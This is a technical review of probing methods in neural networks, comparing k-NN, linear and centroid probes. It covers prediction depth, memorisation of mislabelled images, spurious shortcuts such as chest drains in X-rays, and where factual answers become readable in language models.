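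The width argument does not apply before that ReLU. The first convolution only computes weighted sums of 3,072 pixel values, so any linear boundary on its output is also a linear boundary on the pixels. If logistic regression separates the training set at this point, it could also separate the raw photographs, which would be surprising with 50,000 images. The argument fits the second convolution much better, because that layer receives the ReLU's output.

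Separable training sets are also common in language models when there are few examples. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on logistic probes, tested six small training sets at 28 layers each. A linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations. Measuring depth by training error would therefore place nearly all of these labels at the first few layers.

A critic may object that the choice of probe determines where the decision appears to form. In the same VGG16, logistic regression separates the classes from the start, while k-NN separates them only much later. Preferring k-NN because it gives a wider range of depths assumes that the decision forms gradually. The network's last layer is also a linear readout, so it needs classes that a flat boundary can separate, but it may not need tight clusters.

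If a linear probe can fit random labels, its accuracy on the images used to fit it is not evidence of an early decision. On held-out images, linear probes generally improve with depth too, as Alain and Bengio found, so they could provide their own range of depths. A k-NN depth is therefore specific to k-NN. It gives the layer from which an input lies among stored examples of the predicted class, and the network may have made that class linearly separable earlier.

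### Agreement at the last hidden layer

The choice of probe matters much less near the output. Cohen and colleagues trained a wide residual network (Wide-ResNet 28-10), a small convolutional network (LeNet) and an MLP with one hidden layer of 640 units on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then used each network's last hidden layer to fit a k-NN classifier with $k = 30$, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

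All three classifiers were about as accurate on test images as the networks and usually predicted the same class as the network. For k-NN, this agreement, $P_{\text{SAME}}$, rose during training and was higher in deeper networks, where it approached 100%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that deep classifiers approximate a nearest-neighbour decision in the space of their last hidden layer.

High accuracy alone guarantees some of the agreement between the probes and the network. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90%, however differently they work. Agreement is also unsurprising for logistic regression, because the network's last step has the same form. The k-NN result is more informative because the network's last layer doesn't compare images with stored examples.

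Cohen and colleagues then fitted the same classifiers at every layer of the Wide-ResNet. With the true labels, accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. They also trained the network on random labels, which it can only memorise, and found that memorisation appeared only in the last layers. The k-NN curves are cleaner evidence for this than the linear probes, because a linear probe on a wide enough layer can fit random labels even if the network has not memorised them.

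To follow the comparison during training, they used a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the simple classifier gives to class $i$, and $q_i$ is the network's. For k-NN, $p_i$ can be the share of neighbours in class $i$. Suppose the network gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01. If all 30 neighbours are cats, the divergence is 0.01. If 16 are cats and 14 are dogs, it is 1.46, even though the k-NN probe still returns "cat".

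With true labels, the divergence followed the same trend on training and test images throughout. With random labels, once the network had memorised its training set, the divergence fell towards zero on training images but rose to a constant level on test images. This happened mostly with k-NN and only in some cases with logistic regression and the SVM, so the linear classifiers tracked the network more closely on new images.

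A possible geometric explanation is that a network that memorises random labels has to bring together training images that share only their label. A new image doesn't belong to any of these groups, so its neighbours may have a mixture of labels. The network still computes weighted sums for the new image, and a linear probe fitted to the same layer can approximate them.

The same split appeared with true labels when Cohen and colleagues made the Wide-ResNet overfit by training it on a subset of the images without data augmentation or weight decay. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the trends split after the network had memorised the subset. On CIFAR-100, they split slightly earlier, at a training accuracy of 90%. Cohen and colleagues propose the split as a sign of overfitting.

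It is less clear whether the k-NN probe's label also changes. A network that has memorised its training set often becomes very confident on new images, and this confidence raises the divergence wherever the neighbours' votes are split, even if the label stays the same. If the labels do change, k-NN depths for held-out images in an overfitted network would be late because those images lack suitable neighbours, even where a linear probe already gives the network's answer.

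### Linear probes against density peaks

k-NN needs neighbours of the right class, but the classes don't have to form separate clusters. Doimo compared linear probes with a method that does require separate clusters. The method estimates how densely the images are packed around each point and treats two density peaks as separate clusters only if a sufficiently sparse region lies between them. It makes no use of labels. Afterwards, the adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the true classes, with 0 for a random assignment and 1 for a perfect match.

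Doimo tested how well both methods recovered the 300 classes, and the broader division into animals and objects, in the 90,000 ImageNet photographs from the hub experiment. The test used two networks, ResNet152 and a Vision Transformer with 24 attention blocks. Doimo trained the linear probes on five sixths of the photographs and tested them on the rest. Each probe took channel averages as input in ResNet152, and in the Vision Transformer it took the special token from which the network predicts the class.

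The accuracy of the linear probes rose almost in proportion to depth. In ResNet152 it levelled off around layer 124 for separating animals from objects, and only after layer 151 for separating the 300 classes. By contrast, the density peaks matched neither division until late in the network. Their match with the 300 classes was 0.02 at layer 145, 0.12 at layer 148, 0.4 at layer 151 and about 0.6 at the end.

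In the Vision Transformer, the clusters began to match animals and objects around block 7, and linear accuracy levelled off around block 11. For the 300 classes, the corresponding blocks were 13 and 18. Clusters can therefore start to form while a linear probe is still improving, which it does gradually from early on.

Doimo attributes the difference to labels. A linear probe can use labels to draw a boundary through a uniform cloud of points, but such a cloud has no density peaks. Once a linear probe reaches its best accuracy at separating animals from objects, its accuracy stays the same in all later layers, while the clusters show that the network is splitting those two groups into smaller ones.

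A k-NN probe also uses labels, but only those of nearby points, so it can succeed before the classes form separate peaks. At ResNet152's layer 148, half of an image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its class on average, but the match between clusters and classes was only 0.12. In iGPT, an image generator trained without labels, 35% of the nearest neighbours around layer 20 shared an image's class, against about 0.3% by chance, but the match between clusters and classes was essentially zero at every layer. A k-NN probe can therefore return the right class even when that class has no cluster of its own.

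### A dispute over attention patterns

The k-NN probe's lack of learned weights matters in a disagreement about language models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether models work through a problem in steps. They probed attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a token takes in from each earlier token. They averaged these over the attention heads in each layer, then used k-NN to predict which statements in a prompt were useful and which reasoning step each belonged to.

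One study used k-NN probes to limit how much the probe could learn about the task itself. It also measured every score relative to a randomly initialised model, so 0 means no better than random weights and 100 means perfect. In one task, the language model GPT-2 had to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers, with $k$ from 1 to 8. After GPT-2 was trained on the task, the probe could identify from its attention which numbers were among the $k$ smallest, with scores between 77 and 94. Before that training, the scores were between 6 and 26.

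The probe scores also suggested that GPT-2 finds the $k$ smallest numbers before it picks the right one among them. When the probes used only the attention up to a given layer, the score for the first step was high within the first few layers, while the score for the second became high only at layer 10 of 12. When Hou and colleagues removed the 10% of attention heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank, GPT-2's accuracy fell significantly. Removing 40% of those that focused on particular positions had little effect. These results support their claim that the model uses the pattern, and they do not depend on the choice of probe.

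Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, object that k-NN treats all attention entries equally. Information from earlier text accumulates at certain tokens, especially at the beginning, so some entries should get more weight. They expect the problem to grow with longer prompts and deeper networks. They instead use logistic regression, which learns a weight for each entry. In their comparison, k-NN scores remained relatively low, and on prompts with more irrelevant information the scores differed little between models trained in different ways. They conclude that the linear probe is better suited to revealing what a model can do.

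The objection is again that plain k-NN can't compensate for badly scaled inputs, as a linear probe can. One of Hou and colleagues' results is consistent with this. They gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model logic problems with four worked examples in the prompt. As the number of statements grew from 4 to 24, the score for identifying the useful ones fell from 45 to 9, while the model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. Either the averaged attention became less informative, or k-NN became worse at extracting that information.

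However, the linear probe may score higher because its learned weights solve part of the task, which Hou and colleagues wanted to avoid. Yao and colleagues also report the classification score directly instead of relative to a random model's score, and the two studies used different models and problems. A fair test would apply both probes to the same attention weights and subtract each probe's score on a randomly initialised model. If the linear probe kept its lead, the extra information would have to come from the trained model.

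### Both probes on a model of mouse vision

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, ran both probes on a network that predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual system from video. They showed it 88 short sequences of moving patterns (11 classes, eight directions each) and recorded 2,000 activations per layer. They measured linear separability with logistic regression and local structure with 3-NN.

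| Stage of the network | Logistic regression | 3-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth encoder layer | 74% | 61% |
| Readout | 88% | 63% |
| Output | 77% | 67% |

From the encoder to the readout, the accuracy of the linear probe (logistic regression) rose by 14 percentage points and 3-NN accuracy by only 2. From the readout to the output, linear accuracy fell while 3-NN accuracy rose, so whether the last step appears to make the patterns easier to recognise depends on the probe.

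With 2,000 activations and only 88 sequences, a linear probe could probably fit any labelling, so Bertram and colleagues rightly tested both probes on sequences left out of the fit. But they left out a fifth of the sequences at a time for logistic regression and only one at a time for 3-NN, which gave 3-NN slightly more examples. The 4-point rise in 3-NN accuracy at the output is only three or four sequences, so it is weak evidence that the two probes' accuracies move in opposite directions there. The 25-point gap at the readout is about 22 sequences and much harder to attribute to chance.

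*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* reports a smaller gap in Mitra, a transformer for tables, where k-NN came within about two percentage points of a linear probe at the linear probe's best layer.

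## What the probes show in image classifiers

Most of the evidence on prediction depth comes from experiments that Baldock and colleagues published in 2021, using networks that were small for the time. They trained ResNet18, VGG16 and an MLP with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units on four small-image datasets: SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs). For each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each on a different random 90% of the training images. On average, each image was held out from about 25 of the 250 networks and used to train the rest, so it has both an average held-out depth and an average training depth.

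| Dataset | MLP | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59% | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29% | 45% | 56% |

The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks. They trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the images.

### Agreement between networks

The average depth in ResNet18 is smallest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is roughly how a person might rank the four tasks by difficulty. Within a dataset, images with depth 0 look typical of their class, while those whose predictions settle only at the softmax are often mislabelled or confusing.

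An image's depth also tends to be similar across networks trained from different random starts and, to a lesser degree, across different architectures. The correlation is stronger between ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG16 and the MLP.

Baldock and colleagues measure how strongly networks agree on an image's class, using only networks that did not train on that image. The consensus class is the most common prediction among these networks, and the consensus-consistency, $C^*$, is the fraction of them that predict it. $C^*$ can be high even when most of the networks are wrong. If 20 of 25 networks classify a dog as a cat and the other five classify it correctly, $C^*$ is 0.8.

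In all twelve combinations, the lowest agreement ($C^*$) found at each average held-out depth falls roughly linearly as depth increases. Agreement is almost always high for images with early depths, but varies for those with late depths. This lower bound also holds for images that most networks get wrong, so networks can agree on the same wrong answer for an image with an early depth. Still, predictions with early depths are more accurate on average.

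Part of this bound follows from the definition of depth. Suppose that, for some image, the probes of all networks return the same label $c$ from the input up to layer $\ell$. Any network whose final prediction is not $c$ then has a depth of at least $\ell + 1$. If a share $s$ of the networks predict $c$, the average depth $\overline{\mathrm{PD}}$ is at least $(1-s)(\ell+1)$, and therefore

$$C^* \ge s \ge 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{PD}}}{\ell+1}.$$

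With $\ell = 4$ and an average depth of 1, at least 80% of the networks must agree. The assumption is nearly true at the input, where all networks receive the same pixels and search almost the same reference set. In deeper layers, it holds only if separately trained networks find similar neighbours for the same image. The measured bound is good evidence that the networks' early layers sort images in similar ways, but weaker evidence that a low depth makes an answer stable.

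A more practical test used 25 further ResNet18 networks for each dataset, all trained on the full training set. Baldock and colleagues took the depth of each test image from one network and its consensus-consistency from the other 24. The other networks agreed more on images that had early depths in the first. Someone who can train only one network could therefore use its depths as a rough guide to which answers would stay the same after retraining.

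### Order of learning and margins

Baldock and colleagues also measured each image's "iteration learned", the earliest training step from which the network's prediction for that image no longer changes. In every architecture and dataset they tried, predictions for images with small depths settled earlier in training, on average.

They also compared depth with two margins, which measure how far a prediction is from changing. The output margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the predicted class $i$, which they approximate as

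$$\gamma \approx \min_{j \ne i} \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_i - z_j) \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the lead over class $j$, and the denominator is how fast this lead can shrink as the pixels change. In 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average depth of a test image correlated at −0.70 with the log of its average output margin and at −0.69 with the log of its input margin. Depth accounts for about half of the variance in either log margin. The two correlations are not independent findings, because both margins use the lead over another class.

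Other measures of difficulty are similarly correlated with one another, so these correlations do not distinguish prediction depth from them. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared a range of difficulty scores on CIFAR-10, most averaged over 40 ResNet-20 networks. All the rank correlations between scores were above 0.6, and a single direction accounted for about 85% of the variation. The scores included the iteration at which an example is learned, but not prediction depth. They concluded that a new score's correlation with an existing one must be very high to be notable.

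Kwok and colleagues also found that rankings of individual images are noisy. When they averaged scores over five networks and repeated this with another five, the typical image's position in the ranking shifted by 3% to 10% of the dataset, and some images shifted much more. If prediction depth is as noisy as the scores they tested, a ranking from one network is unreliable for picking out particular images. The scores also depend on architecture. For most of the scores, eight well-chosen images were enough to tell a VGG16 from a ResNet-20.

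### Changing the loss and the optimiser

To test the link with margins, Baldock and colleagues changed how a VGG16 learns. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that keeps rewarding higher confidence even when the answer is already right. They replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss, which for an image of class $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \max(0,\, z_j - z_i).$$

(The paper prints the difference in the opposite order, but describes a loss that has no further effect once the prediction is correct.) They also replaced the usual noisy updates from small batches with very small steps computed on all the images at once. Because each step takes a lot of computation, they used only 4,096 CIFAR-10 photographs, half of horses and half of deer.

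| Loss | Updates | Accuracy | Average output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small batches | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | All images, small steps | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | All images, small steps | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Only both changes together (last row) delayed accurate clustering of the training images until the last layers. The researchers had predicted this, because late clustering means late depths for many images.

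The experiment does not show that small margins cause late depths. Accuracy also fell by 18 percentage points, in a task where guessing gives 50%. The hinge loss alone cut the margin by a factor of more than 250 without pushing the clustering into the last layers. Dividing the weights and offsets of the ordinary network's output layer by 80,000 would reduce its margin from 16 to 0.0002 without changing any hidden representation or any hidden probe's label.

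A likelier explanation is that the combined change left the earlier layers almost untrained. Probes in those layers were only slightly more accurate than probes in a network with random weights. Baldock and colleagues say that many unknowns may contribute, and that they are only reporting the intervention and its outcome.

### Where mislabelled images change sides

Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained five VGG16 networks on them, and followed the mislabelled images from layer to layer. In the early layers, the probes tend to group these images with their original class. In later layers, the probes agree less with the original class and more with the assigned label. The same shift occurs during training, when the network first classifies a mislabelled frog as a frog and later learns its assigned label.

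The early readouts are expected from a vote among neighbours. If a mislabelled frog lies among 30 other frogs and 40% of those also have random labels, about 18 neighbours are still labelled "frog" and the other 12 are spread over many classes, so "frog" wins the vote. The assigned label can win only after the network has moved the image close to others with that label.

Baldock and colleagues connect their results to an earlier claim that early layers generalise while later layers memorise. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*. They trained two residual networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small Vision Transformer on data with 10% of the labels wrong. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time with those from before the network had learned most of the wrong labels. Rewinding the last layers in this way had little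 effect, although it should have erased the memorised labels if those layers held them.

In ResNet-9, they also reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their assigned labels. Because retraining used none of these images, the other layers must already contain what is needed to reproduce their labels. A failure to recover the labels does not show that the reset layer had stored them, since retraining might just have found a different solution.

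Maini and colleagues then switched off channels one by one until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were spread over similar layers in both cases.

These results can be reconciled with the probe results. A few channels in early or middle layers may mark a mislabelled image as an exception while barely changing its distance to other images, and later layers may then amplify that mark until the image's nearest neighbours change. The probe's prediction would then change only in later layers, even though most of the memorising happened in earlier ones. Neither study tested this directly.

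In language classification, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) also found that the layers gradually move mislabelled examples towards their assigned class. The better a model generalises on a task, the more its deeper layers matter for memorisation.

### Four kinds of difficult image

An image's depth can be very different when the network has trained on it. Baldock and colleagues combine its two average depths into four extreme cases, which they illustrate with the birds of CIFAR-10:

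| Held-out depth | Training depth | Their description | Typical birds | Readouts when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Easy | Small garden birds | The true class throughout |
| Early | Late | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky | Usually the same wrong class throughout |
| Late | Early | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches | The true class at first, often a wrong one later |
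| Late | Late | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird | Uncertain at first, sometimes right at the end |

A difficulty score based only on training depth would group a bird that looks like an airplane with a blurred photograph. Held-out depth separates them, because networks that have not trained on the bird image settle on "airplane" in early layers.

The table also shows a danger in using depth to clean a dataset. Mislabelled images share a group with correctly labelled ones that look like something else, and images of rare kinds of bird share a group with useless photographs. Deleting these groups would remove examples that a network needs to recognise unusual birds.

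For images such as the ostriches, the nearest neighbours often include the right class in early layers but not in later ones. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fit this pattern and replaced ResNet18's prediction with the vote of the k-NN probe at layer 4. Accuracy on these images rose from 25% to 98%.

This improvement holds for these images, but the way they were chosen nearly guarantees it. A network usually predicts the correct label for a training image, so an early training depth means the probes return the true class from an early layer on. When the same image is held out, the early layers probably still place it among similar neighbours. A late held-out depth means at least one late probe predicts a different class from the network's final answer. Choosing images with both properties therefore favours cases in which the early probes are right and the network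 is wrong.

The selection also requires the true label, because the training depth comes from networks trained on the image with that label. For a new image, only the held-out depth is available, and a late one could also mean that the image is ambiguous, in which case early votes are unreliable. Even with perfect selection, correcting 73 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would raise accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Showing that the method is useful would require a rule for when to trust layer 4 that doesn't use the label, and a test of that rule on new images.

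*Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026), without such selection, also found better readouts before the end of the network, though much closer to it. The paper divides a VGG-19 and a Vision Transformer into five parts each, removes parts from the top, and fits a new classifier to what remains. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was usually highest with one or two parts removed. Unlike a k-NN vote, this classifier learns its own weights, so some of the gain may come from the fitting.

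### A late jump on ImageNet

Baldock and colleagues expected their results to carry over to larger networks and datasets, but left this to be tested. The nearest comparison is an earlier study by Doimo and colleagues, who measured neighbourhoods in ResNet152 on 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. They did not compute prediction depths. Their measure is the neighbourhood overlap, the average share of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours that carry its own label:

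$$\chi_k^{\ell,\mathrm{gt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\big|\{\, j \in N_k^{(\ell)}(x_i) : y_j = y_i \,\}\big|}{k}$$

Here "gt" stands for ground truth, the true labels. A second version compares two layers $\ell$ and $m$ by the share of neighbours they have in common:

$$\chi_k^{\ell,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\big|N_k^{(\ell)}(x_i) \cap N_k^{(m)}(x_i)\big|}{k}$$

If 12 of an image's 30 neighbours at some layer share its class, the image contributes 0.4 to the average in the first formula. If 15 of the 30 are still its neighbours in the output layer, it contributes 0.5 to the average in the second.

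With $k = 30$, the overlap with the true labels stays near zero for most of ResNet152 and is only 0.10 at layer 142. It then rises to 0.72 within about ten layers. The overlap with the output layer's neighbours also stays close to zero up to layer 142, then reaches 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152.

Between layers 10 and 142, about half of an image's nearest neighbours change every 20 to 30 layers, but the new ones are hardly more likely to share its class. Adjacent layers share about 95% of their neighbours until layer 142, where the overlap drops to 55% in a single step. Doimo and colleagues compare this change to nucleation, the sudden appearance of ordered clusters in a liquid. The hubs described earlier peak at layer 34, well before this drop.

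### Why one study finds a spread and the other a jump

The data are part of the reason. Doimo and colleagues also trained ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, on handwritten digits, and on a harder version of the digits, with each one shrunk and moved to a random place. For the ordinary digits, the overlap was already 0.78 at the input. For CIFAR-10 and the harder digits, the overlap started to rise sooner than for ImageNet, and the rise was sharp only for ImageNet. Since the architecture and the measure were the same, the difference must come from the data and the training that went with them.

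That comparison cannot separate the number of classes from the content of the images. Doimo and colleagues point to ImageNet's hierarchy of classes, which lets a network first separate animals from objects and later divide dogs into breeds. One could test which matters by training the same network separately on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, one of very different things and one of similar things.

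The number of classes also changes what an overlap of 0.10 means. Random neighbours would give an overlap of 0.10 with ten equally common classes, but only 0.003 with 300, so in that case 0.10 is about 30 times chance. A k-NN probe returns the correct label when the right class gets more votes than any other. If three of 30 neighbours share an image's class and the rest are scattered at random over the other 299 classes, the right class wins outright about 97% of the time. Real neighbours are not random, and at layer 142 most images had almost none of their own class while a few had many. Still, an ImageNet probe can start returning correct labels well before the overlap looks high.

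The same network can appear to change gradually or suddenly across its layers, depending on the measure. Doimo and colleagues compared ResNet152's layers with its output using linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which uses the similarities between all pairs of images. Linear CKA rises steadily from the early layers. A version of CKA that counts only very close images rises sharply in the late layers, much like the overlap. The broad arrangement of the images therefore approaches its final form long before the nearest neighbours do.

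Counting layers also exaggerates how late the jump comes. Residual networks have four stages, and ResNet152 has 36 of its 50 blocks in the third, which ends at layer 142. The jump therefore coincides with the last stage, which has only three blocks. If the labels became readable in the last stage of both networks, the change would span 6% of the blocks in ResNet152 and 25% in ResNet18, where the last stage has two of the eight blocks.

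The average overlap can also jump while individual images change at different layers. At layer 151, some images had almost only neighbours of their own class, while others still had almost none. Prediction depth would give these images different values, but the average combines them into one number. Computing the prediction depth of every image in an ImageNet network would show how widely the depths vary.

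Architecture also affects when the class overlap rises. In the thesis that extends this work, Doimo found late rises in ten convolutional networks, which tended to be sharper and closer to the output in deeper networks. But in the Vision Transformer, on the same photographs, about 40% of an image's neighbours already shared its class by block 12 of 24. That share levelled off around 58% between blocks 15 and 19 and ended at 75%. Using 300 ImageNet classes is therefore not enough on its own to produce a late rise.

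### Early depths as a warning of misleading cues

In the main later use of prediction depth, Murali and colleagues looked for spurious features, cues that go with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. They argue that such a cue does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the real content. An early depth on a hard task can therefore be a bad sign, contrary to the usual reading.

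Researchers tested this with pairs of images, one stacked above the other. The bottom image showed the real content, and the top image was a cue that matched the label perfectly during training. They measured the average depth of each kind of image separately, trained ResNet18 on the pairs, and then blanked out the top image.

| Cue (top) | Depth | Content (bottom) | Depth | Accuracy without the cue |
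|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.8 | Clothes | 3.9 | 99.0% |
| Digits | 2.2 | Clothes | 3.9 | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.8 | Japanese characters | 5.0 | 98.3% |
| Digits | 2.2 | Japanese characters | 5.0 | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.8 | Digits | 2.2 | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch | 1.1 | Digits | 2.2 | 68.8% |

Each task had two classes, so 50% is chance. The network learned the content and barely needed the cue when the cue was harder than the content, but when the cue was easier, the network relied on it and usually learned almost nothing else. In the last row, the two depths are close, and the result had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across four training runs.

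In a cleaner test, adding a white patch to images of Japanese characters, at a position that depended on the class, lowered the average depth in VGG16 from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with the patch classified only about 8% of the original characters correctly, compared with about 98% for one trained without it.

Chest X-rays contain a naturally occurring shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is often visible in the image, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. In a 121-layer network, the average depth at which the decision formed was 53 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 75 when none did. The chance that the network scored a random sick patient above a random healthy one fell from 94% with drains to 74% without.

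In all the experiments, suspicious peaks were visible within two passes through the training data, when accuracy alone gave no sign of a problem. In the X-ray network, peaks at layers 4 and 40 were visible after one pass and stayed nearly constant afterwards.

Ordinary digits also have early depths, so an early peak does not prove that there is a cue, or identify it. One has to know that the task should be hard and then check what the network responds to. Murali and colleagues checked this with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a readout. They also took a ResNet-18 that had learned to tell cows from birds by the grass or water behind them, and retrained it with every combination of animal and background equally common. The depths moved towards later layers. Accuracy on the test photographs was 80.2% after retraining, compared with 59.9% for the original network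 on photographs with the usual backgrounds swapped.

Ranking whole datasets by difficulty may not require probing the layers. Murali and colleagues replaced prediction depth with the uncertainty of a group of linear classifiers and got the same ranking, from the characters with a patch to CIFAR-10.

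## Transformers: where the answer becomes readable and whether the model uses it

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a probe can vote on those classes at every layer, but a language model can answer a question with almost any words. Rana therefore asks questions whose answers recur. They cover 2,256 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and have only 62 different answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. "What country is X a citizen of?" and "Which country is the film X from?" can both have the answer Argentina, so the subject and type of question vary while the answer stays the same.

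Rana put each question, in up to three wordings, to four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt after every layer.

### Centroids in place of neighbours

For each layer and each answer $a$, Rana averages the representations of the training questions $Q_a$ that the model answered with $a$:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q$$

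The centroid for Argentina therefore includes questions that the model wrongly answered with "Argentina". To read a new question, the probe whitens the question's representation and returns the answer whose centroid is nearest, considering only answers of the same kind, such as the 24 countries. Readability is the share of test questions for which the probe returns the model's own answer. The test questions are about different people, places and films from the training questions, so a question can't match a centroid just because a rewording of it went into the average.

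A centroid probe looks like a k-NN probe with one stored example per class, but its boundaries are those of a linear probe. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert h - c_a \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,c_a \cdot h + \lVert c_a \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest $c_a \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c_a \rVert^2$. This is a weighted sum of activations plus an offset, with weights that come from averaging rather than fitting. Such a probe fails on the earlier four-corner example, where cats occupy two opposite corners of a square and dogs the other two, because both centroids lie near the middle of the square. A 3-NN probe classifies all 16 points correctly.

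In return, a centroid is less noisy than single neighbours because it is an average. Rana has roughly 50 training questions per answer, so a 30-neighbour probe would need more than half of an answer's questions for a unanimous vote. Common answers also gain no extra votes, because each answer has one centroid. And because a centroid is a definite point, one can move a representation to it and see what the model does.

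### A jump at one layer

Let $R(\ell)$ be the readability at layer $\ell$ and $R_0$ the level expected by chance, which is one over the number of candidate answers, averaged over the questions. The onset layer is the first to cover half the distance from chance to the peak:

$$\ell^{*} = \min\Big\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_m R(m) - R_0\big)\Big\}$$

Rana chooses this layer using only the training questions, computing the centroids from half of the subjects and measuring readability on the other half. The readability figures below come from the test questions.

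| Model | Onset layer | Share of depth | Layer before | Onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, chance is between 4% and 10% depending on the kind of answer, so the halfway point is about 50%. Readability crosses it between layers 14 and 15, rising by 39 to 48 percentage points within one layer. The size of this step is striking, whereas any curve that rises from chance has an onset layer, even a gradual one.

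The onset layer describes a whole set of questions, so it does not show how they differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, about a third of the answers are readable one layer before the onset, and readability rises by another 23 points after it. Some answers must therefore become readable at later layers than others, but Rana does not report a depth for each question.

Two controls measure how much readability the procedure produces without information from the model. Rana gets 6% to 8% after shuffling the answers among facts of the same kind, and 11% to 18% after replacing the model's representation with a vector computed from the question's spelling, since a name's spelling can suggest a country. With the model's own representation, readability is already 20% to 55% before the jump, and it doesn't grow as the jump approaches. Rana suggests that the model may represent something about the name before it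 retrieves the fact, which the spelling control wouldn't capture.

Whitening can change which centroid is nearest, so Rana also checked the original coordinates. The check used the average squared distance of the centroids from their common centre, divided by the average squared distance of questions from their own answer's centroid. This ratio rises 16- to 25-fold over the network. On a log scale, the steps into and out of the onset layer together account for 16% to 32% of the rise, compared with 5% to 13% if every layer contributed equally. The ratio then keeps rising for about ten more layers, so the questions start to gather around their centroids quite suddenly but take much longer to finish.

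The jump is far smaller for sports (7 to 19 points) than for the other kinds of answer (41 to 52 points). Sports are the only answers that are not names, but they also have the fewest candidates and come from a single type of question, so the data can't show which of these differences explains the smaller jump.

A different kind of probe works best at a similar depth. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) uses a linear probe to distinguish facts that a model knows from facts it doesn't, before the model has written anything. The probe's accuracy peaks at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, one layer after Rana's onset, and 65% to 69% of the way through two larger Gemma models. However, accuracy is nearly as high across a broad range of layers, so the exact position of the peak means little.

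### What the centroids represent

Questions with the same answer often share a wording or a type of fact, and the probe might respond to those similarities rather than to the answer. When Rana built the centroids from one type of question and tested them on others, readability in Llama-3.1-8B at 90% of depth was 91%, compared with 94% for the usual centroids. Centroids built from the plain questions worked as well on the reworded questions as the usual centroids did.

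The probe may instead be detecting the model's preparation to write a particular word. Rana removed from every representation the directions that the output stage uses to score the answer names, then rebuilt the centroids. Readability in Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 94%. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, but Rana points out that a plan to write a word need not lie along the output directions in the middle of the network.

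When two models answered the same question differently, 66% to 88% of the representations at the onset layer were closer to the centroid of the model's own answer than to that of the other model's answer. Centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer less often, in 61% to 75% of test questions. This is still somewhat higher than the models' own accuracies of 48% to 67%. The gap does not necessarily mean that the models encode facts that they do not output, because the probe chooses from 10 to 24 candidates while the model can give any answer.

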